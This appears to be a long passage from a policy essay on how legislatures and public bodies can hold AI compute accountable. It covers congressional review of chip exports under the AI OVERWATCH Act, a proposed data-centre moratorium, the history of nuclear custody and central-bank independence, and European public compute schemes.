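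In July 2025 Congress agreed to President Trump's request to cancel about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid, as the 1974 act provides. At the end of August Trump asked to cancel another $4.9 billion. Fewer than 45 days remained in the fiscal year, so the money would expire before the act required him to release it. Aid groups sued, and a federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep holding about $4 billion, because the government had made a strong enough case at that early stage that the act barred the groups from suing. The Court's order was provisional, but the money expired four days later.

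The GAO found during 2025 that the administration had broken the act in several other cases, including payments for electric-vehicle chargers and for Head Start, a preschool programme, but it did not sue. In January 2026 the administration froze more than $10 billion in childcare and family assistance for five states with Democratic governors. The states sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the freeze within days.

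These disputes were about an executive that refused to spend. Stopping an executive from spending should be easier, since officials who pay out money without an appropriation risk their jobs and, in theory, prosecution. But the administration stretched this rule in October 2025. Congress had not passed the year's defence funding, and the administration paid soldiers with about $8 billion that Congress had provided for military research. Few members of Congress wanted to object to soldiers being paid.

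The power of the purse still restrains a determined president, but much less reliably than the constitutional text suggests. It depends on someone having the right to sue and a court acting before the money expires. A legislature that wanted similar control over compute would need to specify in the statute who can sue and how a court can act in time.

### The weaker rule for arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the president to notify Congress before large arms sales. In 2025, a government-to-government sale needed formal notice if it included at least $14 million of major defence equipment, $50 million of weapons and services in total, or $200 million of construction. For NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the thresholds were $25 million, $100 million and $300 million. After notifying Congress, the administration must wait 30 days, or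 15 for those allies, before concluding the sale. In April 2025 Trump told officials to work with Congress on raising the thresholds.

Congress could originally block an arms sale by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ended this kind of arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case that arose when the House of Representatives voted on its own to reverse immigration officials' decision to suspend Jagdish Chadha's deportation. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. In 1986 Congress rewrote the arms law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

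A president who proposes a sale will normally veto a resolution against it, so opponents need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators can save the sale. If the sale instead needed Congress's consent in advance, a majority of either chamber could block it, and 41 senators often could too, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate.

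Congress has never blocked an arms sale by a joint resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when Ronald Reagan vetoed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency, as the law allows, to skip the waiting period for 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales. Trump vetoed all three, and no override attempt won more than 46 votes in the Senate.

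This record somewhat understates Congress's influence. Administrations usually show a planned sale to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before formally notifying Congress, and often wait if one of them objects. Senators held up a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey until Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO in January 2024. But no statute requires administrations to wait, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with sales to Israel despite a hold by the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

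### What the AI Overwatch Act would do

In December 2025 the Trump administration was moving to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. House Republicans responded by calling for congressional oversight of chip exports modelled on its oversight of arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to that effect, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

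Under Mast's bill, review begins whenever officials intend to license a powerful data-centre chip for a buyer in a "country of concern". These countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The bill also covers buyers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of these countries. It sets no minimum value, so in principle even a licence for a single chip needs review. It also forbids general licences, which let officials approve many exports at once.

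The main test of a chip's power is its "total processing performance", roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The bill covers any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and the H100 and H200 both score about 15,800. It also covers chips that can move at least 1,400 gigabytes a second to and from memory. Nvidia designed the H20, its earlier chip for China, to score just under 2,400, which is too low for the bill's tests of arithmetic speed, but the bill would still cover it because it moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second.

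At least 30 days before approving a licence, the Commerce Department must send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It must identify the buyer and the number of chips, and certify that:

- enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer has not supported the other country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and will not;
- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers;
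- the sale will not reduce the American lead in total computing power over the buyer's country.

The department must also supply the analysis behind each certification. Congress can then stop the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) described the two committees as having 30 days to review and potentially block licences. The committees would receive the papers, but after *Chadha* they could not block a licence themselves.

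In April 2026 senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). In June Mast proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add a revised text to the House defence bill.

| | Mast's bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
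|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 if sent between 10 July and 7 September | Same as the Senate bill |
| How Congress can block a licence | Joint resolution enacted within 30 days | No special procedure in the review clause | Joint resolution enacted within 30 days |
| Most powerful chips | Same review as other covered chips | Commerce must refuse every licence | Commerce must refuse every licence |

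The ban in the two later versions applies to chips that score 21,000 or more, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation but not the H200. It also covers many less powerful chips if they first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not avoid the ban by designing a new chip just below the limit. All three versions would cancel existing licences and block new ones until two weeks after the government sends Congress a strategy on chip exports.

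Congress then attached the measure to its annual defence bill. The Senate's version extended the ban on the most powerful chips for 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carried a statement from Banks. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last committee chair whose approval was needed had agreed to include the measure. As Faisal described it, the measure would ban Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and include a provision against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

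House and Senate negotiators released the compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. It contains the AI Overwatch Act and two companion measures, one on tracking chips and one on chipmaking equipment, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to both chambers for final votes. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

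### Whether it would bind a president

Judging by the record on arms sales, the 30-day review would rarely if ever stop a licence that the president wanted to grant. Opponents would again need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and under Mast's texts the resolution must become law within 30 days of the notice. The president may take ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president used all of them, Congress would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution and override the veto. Mast's original bill used the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales, which makes it harder for leaders or a minority to prevent a vote, but his June amendment left this out of its clause on resolutions. The longer summer notice would help little, because the amendment still gave Congress only 30 days to enact a resolution.

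The blocking clause also adds little to Congress's legal powers, because Congress can already forbid an export at any time by passing an ordinary law. The review adds a guaranteed pause and a file of documents. Both are useful, since members cannot object to a licence they do not know about. But the public might learn very little. Mast's amendment would allow a resolution to disclose only the type and number of chips and the buyer. In Bovens's terms, this would be accountability to two committees, and voters would have to rely on those committees to tell them when something was wrong.

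The required certifications could restrain officials more than the threat of a vote does. China's laws oblige companies to assist its security services, so an official would need unusual confidence to certify that a Chinese buyer will never support those services, even indirectly. A cautious department might stop approving licences altogether, but a less scrupulous one could sign anyway. It is hard to see who could then take the department to court, a problem that was also central to the 2025 dispute over foreign aid.

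Mast's original bill is stricter than the arms law in one respect, because it has no emergency exception like the one Trump used in 2019.

The ban on Blackwell-class chips is much stronger than the review, because Congress itself makes the decision, officials have no discretion to grant a licence, and a company that exports without one commits a crime. But the president regains a power when the 18-month ban lapses, whereas the Crown lost one when a Mutiny Act lapsed. A president who wants to sell Blackwell chips to China can do so by waiting until 2028, provided Congress fails to agree on an extension.

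Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's H.R. 5022, introduced in August 2025, is closer to the Mutiny Acts. According to the legislation tracker congress.wiki, it would forbid each shipment of advanced AI chips to China until Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it, with narrow exceptions. Congress would thus consent in advance, and *Chadha* is no obstacle because each approval would itself be a law. The bill would also amount to a near-total ban, because Congress struggles to pass its annual budget on time and is unlikely to pass separate laws for individual chip orders.

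Congress can also use the defence bill as leverage. It has passed one every year for more than half a century, and in January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of one. If members objected strongly enough to a chip licence, they could forbid the export in the next bill. Such attempts can also fail. Faisal notes that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

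### The arguments over congressional review

In its January 2026 endorsement of the House bill, FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy, compares the bill to the review Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Its case for treating chips like weapons is mostly about China. According to the group's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The group also argues that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for scarce chips.

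These are arguments for restricting exports, and a president could accept them without giving Congress any role. Warren made a more direct case for legislative control in September 2026, during the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported her view that policy on AI exports should be set by legislation, not by talks between the administration and China attended by technology executives. This is probably the best reason for the review, because an administration can offer export licences in exchange for concessions in a trade negotiation. A duty to send Congress the reasons makes it harder to present such a deal as a security judgement.

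The chip industry has argued that restrictions would stifle innovation and hand the market to competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that if Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, they will build on Huawei's instead and the United States will lose influence over them. Mast's bill and the Senate bill both require the government to assess whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips.

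The industry's most detailed objections concern the companion bills. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, led a letter against mandatory location tracking. The letter warned that even "creating the impression" of more government control over American technology would do harm. The same worry applies to congressional review, because a foreign customer may not want to depend on a supplier whose sales can become a political dispute. But the worry matters less for countries that already face a near-ban, and the Senate bill would make it easier for trusted American companies to install chips in many other countries.

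The sums at stake are also smaller than the lobbying might suggest. Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At a Senate hearing in December, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier bill and asked why Huang now supported the new one. Faisal wrote that month that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. If few companies apply for licences, Congress may have little to review at first.

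### Data centres that need no public money

Export review covers chips that leave the country, but American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and much of it is in the United States. The comparison with money and armies fits these companies poorly, because William III had to ask Parliament for money, whereas Google and Microsoft can pay for data centres from profits or loans. If the legislature does nothing, they can build. To get something like consent in advance, it first has to pass a law that forbids construction without its approval.

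Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a law in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed further legislation. That legislation would have to require the federal government to review AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains from AI, and prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment. It would also have to let communities approve or reject sites, require new centres to provide union jobs, and deny them government subsidies.

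The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts if they have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Based on figures from Sastry and colleagues, 20 megawatts can power at most about 16,000 H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

The moratorium would reverse the position in arms sales, because lifting it would take a new law. A majority in either chamber could therefore keep it in place, as could a president with the support of 34 senators. The companies would need Congress to pass that law, so they would have a strong reason to explain themselves. However, the conditions are less secure than they look, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium even if none of them had been met.

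The moratorium's main weakness as a means of accountability is that it restricts building data centres but not using them. Companies could continue to train and run models in existing data centres without asking anyone. Since new competitors could not build, the moratorium might strengthen the companies that already own the most compute. Its effect on these companies depends on whether "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined, includes replacing old chips with new ones. If it does, existing owners would gradually fall behind as well. If it does not, they could multiply their computing power inside the same buildings, within the limits of their electricity supply.

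Sanders's bill would also require quarterly public reports on each AI data centre's finances, energy, water, emissions and jobs, which the Energy Department could check by subpoena and inspection. A community could use the reports to judge a data centre's local effects. But the listed items do not include the number of chips or the models a company trains on them, so the reports would be of little help to a legislature worried about a dangerous model or a seizure of power.

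The ban on subsidies would also remove one of the few ways legislatures can use their control of public money to influence private compute. Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax, and a legislature that grants a tax break can attach conditions or let it expire. Ending subsidies may still be good policy for other reasons.

Developers already need local governments' consent for many sites, because they may need rezoning or a connection to city water. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, which would have given it city water. That December the council of Chandler, also in Arizona, unanimously rejected another large data centre. Both votes took effect immediately, and the residents who would live with the noise and the demand for water and power could vote the councillors out.

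However, when one place refuses a project, it often moves elsewhere. The developer of Project Blue went back to the surrounding county with a design that used much less water. Councils also have less bargaining power when a neighbouring town wants the tax revenue. Developers often ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may not learn who will use a site until late in the process. Courts can help keep the public informed. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided Prince William County's approval of a vast data-centre development because the county had not given proper public notice.

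A local vote is also a single decision about land. Once a data centre is running, the council normally has no annual vote on whether it may continue, and no authority over what its chips compute. A town of 50,000 people is also not the right body to decide whether a company should train a model that could affect everyone else. On the model of the Mutiny Acts, permission to operate the largest clusters could instead lapse unless a national legislature renewed it at regular intervals. The United States has no such requirement. Congress would have to overcome the companies' opposition once to create it, and the companies would then have to win each renewal.

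## Public custody and independent agencies

A legislature that had to renew permission for the largest clusters would still need someone to run or supervise them between votes. One option is custody, in which a public body holds the resource. The US government took custody of its plutonium and enriched uranium in 1946. Another is delegated control, in which an agency makes decisions within a legal mandate without politicians approving each one. Most central banks set interest rates this way.

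Public custody and control delegated to an independent agency both differ from regulating private owners. A regulator tells the owner of a data centre what it must not do and then has to find out whether the owner obeyed, whereas a custodian runs the data centre and can decline to start a job. A single agency can have both custody and delegated control, as America's nuclear agency did, while a central bank has wide discretion over a banking system that is mostly in private hands.

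### Nuclear material under civilian commissioners

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the army's control of the wartime bomb project and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The president chose its five civilian members, and the Senate approved them. The commission owned all the fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) produced in the United States, and nearly all the plants that made it.

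Contractors ran most of those plants for the AEC. General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. A public compute programme would probably also use contractors, since few governments employ people who can run a cluster of 100,000 chips. Public ownership therefore does not settle who is accountable when something goes wrong, because the owner and the operator can blame each other.

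Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, an unusually powerful oversight body of nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about matters members had not known to ask about. The committee also handled atomic legislation for both chambers. From the mid-1950s, AEC construction had to be authorised in a committee bill before Congress could fund it, and in 1963 Congress extended this rule to the agency's whole budget.

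But hardly anyone could check the committee. Its members could not share secrets with the rest of Congress or with voters, and many of them became enthusiasts for the technology. Brien McMahon, its chairman, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. By the 1970s critics regarded the committee as the nuclear industry's closest ally in Congress, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A small, secret committee on frontier AI could easily become just as attached to the technology it oversees.

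Civilian custody of the weapons themselves did not last either. The 1946 act let the president decide whether the armed forces could hold them. Truman refused the military's request in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, but in April 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the air force the nuclear cores for nine bombs. Eisenhower handed over many more so that forces overseas could use them quickly. Lyndon Johnson gave the military the rest in 1967, by which time the government relied partly on coded locks to control the weapons. None of these transfers needed a vote in Congress. A government could turn a public research cluster into a military one just as gradually, unless the law requires the legislature to approve the change.

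### An agency that promoted what it regulated

In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own nuclear reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and in 1964 it let them own the fuel too. The commission had to persuade electricity companies to build reactors and judge whether those reactors were safe. In 1965 researchers working for the AEC found that the worst possible accident could do far more damage than the agency's published estimate. The agency did not release their work until 1973. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some government specialists testified that they doubted the AEC's assurances about emergency cooling systems.

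Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave the licensing and safety of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research, promotion and the weapons plants to a different agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. This largely resolved the conflict of interest for civilian power, but the government continued to supervise itself at the weapons plants. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, looking for environmental crimes, and the contractor that had run it pleaded guilty in 1992.

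An agency that owns computing clusters will want them to be busy and successful, so a different agency should decide whether what runs on them is safe.

### Why central banks are independent

Governments made central banks independent mainly because politicians are tempted to misuse interest rates. A rate cut before an election can raise employment for a while, and the inflation it causes comes later. President Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election.

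In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government's promise to keep inflation low does not work. If people believe the promise, they settle for small pay rises, and the government can then create a short boom by letting prices rise faster than it promised. But people expect this and demand bigger pay rises from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. A promise from officials who never face an election is easier to believe.

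The idea of a government limiting its own power by giving control to an independent body is older than the theory. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the Federal Reserve, the Supreme Court recounts how Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless. To restrain itself, Congress then chartered the Bank of North America, whose directors answered to private stockholders.

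Independent central banks still have to account for themselves. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. The Bank publishes each decision with the minutes of the meeting and how each committee member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it and when inflation should return to target. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can take over the decision, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve.

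The penalties for missing the inflation target are mild. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the governor of the Bank of England wrote a series of letters and kept his job. But the Bank still has to use the letters to explain a failure that anyone can see, on a date it does not choose.

The Federal Reserve has a vaguer legal mandate, to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Its chair testifies to Congress twice a year. It publishes minutes three weeks after each interest-rate meeting and full transcripts after about five years. The Government Accountability Office can audit much of its work but not its decisions on monetary policy. Bills to remove that limit passed the House in 2012 and 2014, and one failed in the Senate in 2016. The limit protects officials from having members of Congress second-guess each vote, but it leaves Congress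 without its usual auditor for the bank's most important decisions. Congress also cannot threaten the bank's budget, which does not depend on annual votes.

The central bank model fits compute only in part. Governments are tempted to trade safety for short-term gains, for example by allowing a risky training run because a rival country is ahead. But a compute agency would have no equivalent of the inflation rate, a single published number by which everyone can judge a central bank. A law could create a rough substitute by requiring an open letter whenever the agency let a large run begin before finishing its safety review.

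### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

American law protected the heads of many agencies from dismissal for political reasons until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in 2026. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. The Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), it explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld such protections.

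Under the majority's theory of accountability, officials who exercise executive power answer to the president because the president can dismiss them, and the president answers to the people. This theory resembles Bovens's chain of delegation but gives much less weight to legislatures, courts and other forums that can question an official directly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the result was "a president who emerges with far greater power than ever before", as quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*.

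On the same day, the justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Supreme Court voted five to four to leave her in office while the lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. The majority also found that the governors' protection from dismissal without cause was constitutional, because monetary policy had been outside presidential control since the country's earliest national banks. A governor's misconduct must be fairly serious to count as cause for dismissal.

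A new American compute regulator would probably fall under *Slaughter*. Like the Federal Trade Commission, it would write rules, investigate companies and punish them, and it would have no tradition like that of the early banks to support an exception. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the NRC among the agencies the ruling affects, so independence is no longer secure even at the agency Congress created to separate nuclear safety from nuclear promotion. Trump had already removed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

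Such a regulator can still be useful after the ruling. Congress can write a detailed mandate, require the agency to give public reasons for its decisions, control its budget and let courts annul unlawful decisions. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the justices did not directly decide whether lower-ranking officials and career civil servants can keep their protections, though it expects challenges. But an agency is a weak safeguard against a president who might use compute to seize power if that president can dismiss its leaders.

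Policy may also become less stable. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, told NPR that regulation already swings between administrations and that the swings will probably grow. Larger swings would be awkward for an industry that plans data centres years ahead and could encourage companies to wait for a friendlier president.

The ruling concerns the federal government, so American states can still create independent boards under their own constitutions. Britain and the EU can make their own arrangements too.

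### How much compute the public holds

Public institutions once owned most of the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts their share of the computing power in its dataset at about 60% in 2019 and 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The true shift may be larger, because companies are less likely to publish details of their supercomputers.

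"Public compute" can also have a broader meaning than public custody. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses the term for any scheme that spends government money to give particular groups access to computing, including state-owned supercomputers, networks of smaller centres, and vouchers that researchers spend with commercial cloud companies. Vouchers give the public no ownership of the hardware, and Davies and Vipra warn that they may simply subsidise established cloud companies.

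The main American programme for researchers, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), mixes these approaches by combining government supercomputers with donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, calculated that its pilot offered computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 is roughly 350 times that. According to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026), the pilot supported more than 700 projects in two years, and Nvidia gave researchers at least four of its DGX machines, typically 32 GPUs in all, for a month or more.

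NAIRR is becoming more permanent. Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reported that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin would jointly run its operations centre. The National Science Foundation is also starting a $100 million programme, initially with 10 regional hubs, according to Bennet (2026) in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. By comparison, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, an average of more than $100 million a day.

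In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. At the chips' rated speeds, the machine would match more than 200,000 H100s, or about an eighth of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025.

Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. The government plans to expand its national AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Germany's JUPITER, a shared European machine under the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, has about 24,000 similar chips. By July 2026 EuroHPC had deployed 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI Factories, according to the EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

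China has gone further towards treating compute as a public utility, though its voters cannot remove the officials in charge of it. Nagar and Eaves describe a national network of data centres and supercomputers, led by Huawei and a state laboratory, along with more than 30 computing centres that cities have launched.

### Who gets time on public machines

Public programmes mostly allocate compute as research funders allocate grants. In Europe the process depends on the size of the request, as the Czech supercomputing centre IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) sets out for companies:

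| Type of access | GPU hours | How EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | Technical check, about 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | Technical check, about 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2,400,000 | Expert review, about 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

Expert reviewers score a proposal's excellence, its innovation and likely impact, and the quality of its plan, but none of these criteria is a safety test. Industrial users can receive up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of access time, and small AI companies pay nothing (ADR Association, 2025). According to the EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, users must afterwards submit a report, acknowledge the programme in publications and help to publicise their results.

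This is real but modest accountability. Applicants explain their plans to a forum that can refuse them, and they report back. However, the forum asks whether the project deserves public money, and a user who turns in a poor report risks little beyond having the next application rejected.

### Larger allocations, closer scrutiny

In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and other AI governance researchers proposed tiered access to Britain's planned AI Research Resource. People who wanted larger amounts of compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review. The official review had included only a short paragraph on the new risks of compute-intensive AI and made no practical recommendations about them.

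Tiered access has an advantage over regulation because the public body owns the machines and can set terms for their use without new power over anyone. EuroHPC already has experts review the largest requests it receives, so adding questions about misuse would take little extra work.

The proposal cannot reach the companies people worry about most, because they own chips or rent them from private suppliers. EuroHPC's largest allocation, 2.4 million GPU hours, equals just over six days on the 16,000 chips Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. On H100-class chips running at 40% of their rated speed, the allocation would provide about 3 × 10^24 operations, probably less than a hundredth of the computation used in the largest training runs in 2025.

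But tiered access could matter for specialised models. At the same speed, 50,000 GPU hours provide about 7 × 10^22 operations, more than twenty times the number used to train AlphaFold 2. A company can get that much after only a technical check. A sensible scheme would therefore consider a project's subject as well as its size, so that a small project on dangerous biology received more attention than a large one on weather forecasting.

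Public compute can also improve accountability indirectly, by letting outsiders study what companies build. In its earlier evidence to the British *Future of compute review*, the group argued that more compute for universities would strengthen scrutiny of commercial research. Whittlestone and colleagues added that access to companies' finished models might achieve this more directly than giving academics chips. They were probably right, since no university can afford to reproduce a frontier model to test it.

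### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's next project is much larger, and the public will control less of it. The EU plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI Factories. The European Commission has spoken of about 100,000 chips per site. Seven sites of that size with Blackwell-class chips would have the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The first site is unlikely to open before 2028.

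The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating countries must contribute at least as much. The EU can take its share as part-ownership for at least five years or as a guaranteed purchase of computing time. Under the July 2026 call, the EU buys computing time, so the companies have custody of the equipment and the public is a large customer with special rights.

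Those rights are still considerable. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, with members from the Commission and the countries that helped to pay. The private consortium needs its approval before it:

- gives access to organisations from outside the EU, if this might threaten European interests or security;
- changes the ownership or control of the gigafactory, or moves critical assets abroad;
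- significantly changes the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

EuroHPC's governing board also decides who may use the EU's share of the computing time, which is free for public bodies and for small companies' innovation projects. By the end of January each year, the operator must submit an audit report on how users spent that time in the previous financial year.

The audit duty does not extend to the rest of the machine. If the public pays for a third of the equipment, private users could use the other two-thirds for a model that the auditors never examine. But the regulation requires each contract to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" to protect the EU's interests and security, so the strength of oversight depends largely on how officials draft and enforce the contracts.

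Elected representatives have a limited role. The governance bodies consist of officials, and the Council adopted the regulation after asking the European Parliament only for its opinion. National parliaments have more influence because they vote on budgets. In November 2026 EuroHPC extended one of the two tender deadlines to February 2027 so that countries could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

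The European Commission also has a mild version of the AEC's conflict of interest. It helps govern EuroHPC and wants the gigafactories to succeed, but its AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, including any that companies train there.

### A single public project or a compute regulator

Some proposals would put the most advanced AI development under public control. In November 2024 the USCC, the congressional commission on China, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Others have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries jointly fund.

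A public frontier project would need public money every year, so legislatures could control it through its budget, which they cannot do with private data centres. The budget would have to be very large to keep up with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. If the project sold computing time to cover its costs, taxpayers would pay less, but legislatures would lose some of this control, as they do with the Federal Reserve, which funds itself.

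The USCC's version of a national project relied on large government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so it could have increased those companies' power without moving the chips into public custody. A purely national project would also put the strongest AI systems under one executive, the danger that led Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar to advise against centralisation. No single president or prime minister could take over a project owned by several countries without the other governments noticing, but such a project would be slower, and governments might disagree about who may use the results.

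An independent regulator would leave the chips with their owners. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced AI. After *Slaughter*, the body's leaders could hardly be independent of the president, at least if they had ordinary enforcement powers. But a regulator would need far less money than a public frontier project, and it could oversee all large developers instead of competing with them.

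### Whether public ownership is accountable by nature

People who favour public ownership often assume that a public owner must answer to the public. Common Wealth, a British think tank that Davies and Vipra cite, argues for public ownership of AI itself so that the public can decide how the technology develops.

The nuclear record suggests that public ownership and independent oversight do not always ensure accountability. In December 1949, operators at Hanford released a large amount of radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside as part of a secret military experiment. The government owned the plant, a civilian commission supervised it, and a powerful congressional committee supervised the commission. Local residents did not learn of the release until 1986.

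Public ownership also made it harder to impose consequences for harm. People who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada sued the federal government over cancers in their families. A trial judge found for some of them in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 1987 because the law shields the government from lawsuits over many policy choices. A private company could not have claimed that immunity in its own right. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until 1990.

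Advocates of public ownership reply, with good reason, that secrecy and the arms race caused most of this, not ownership. Few public computers need as much secrecy as a nuclear weapons plant. Public ownership also eventually helped expose the Hanford release, because citizens could demand the government records that held the evidence. A private company can usually keep its internal documents confidential unless a court or regulator forces it to disclose them or a whistleblower leaks them.

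Many advocates of public ownership do not claim that it is enough. Davies and Vipra describe public ownership and public accountability as separate tests of a programme. They recommend protecting public compute strategies from industry lobbying and exploring conditions on who may use the machines.

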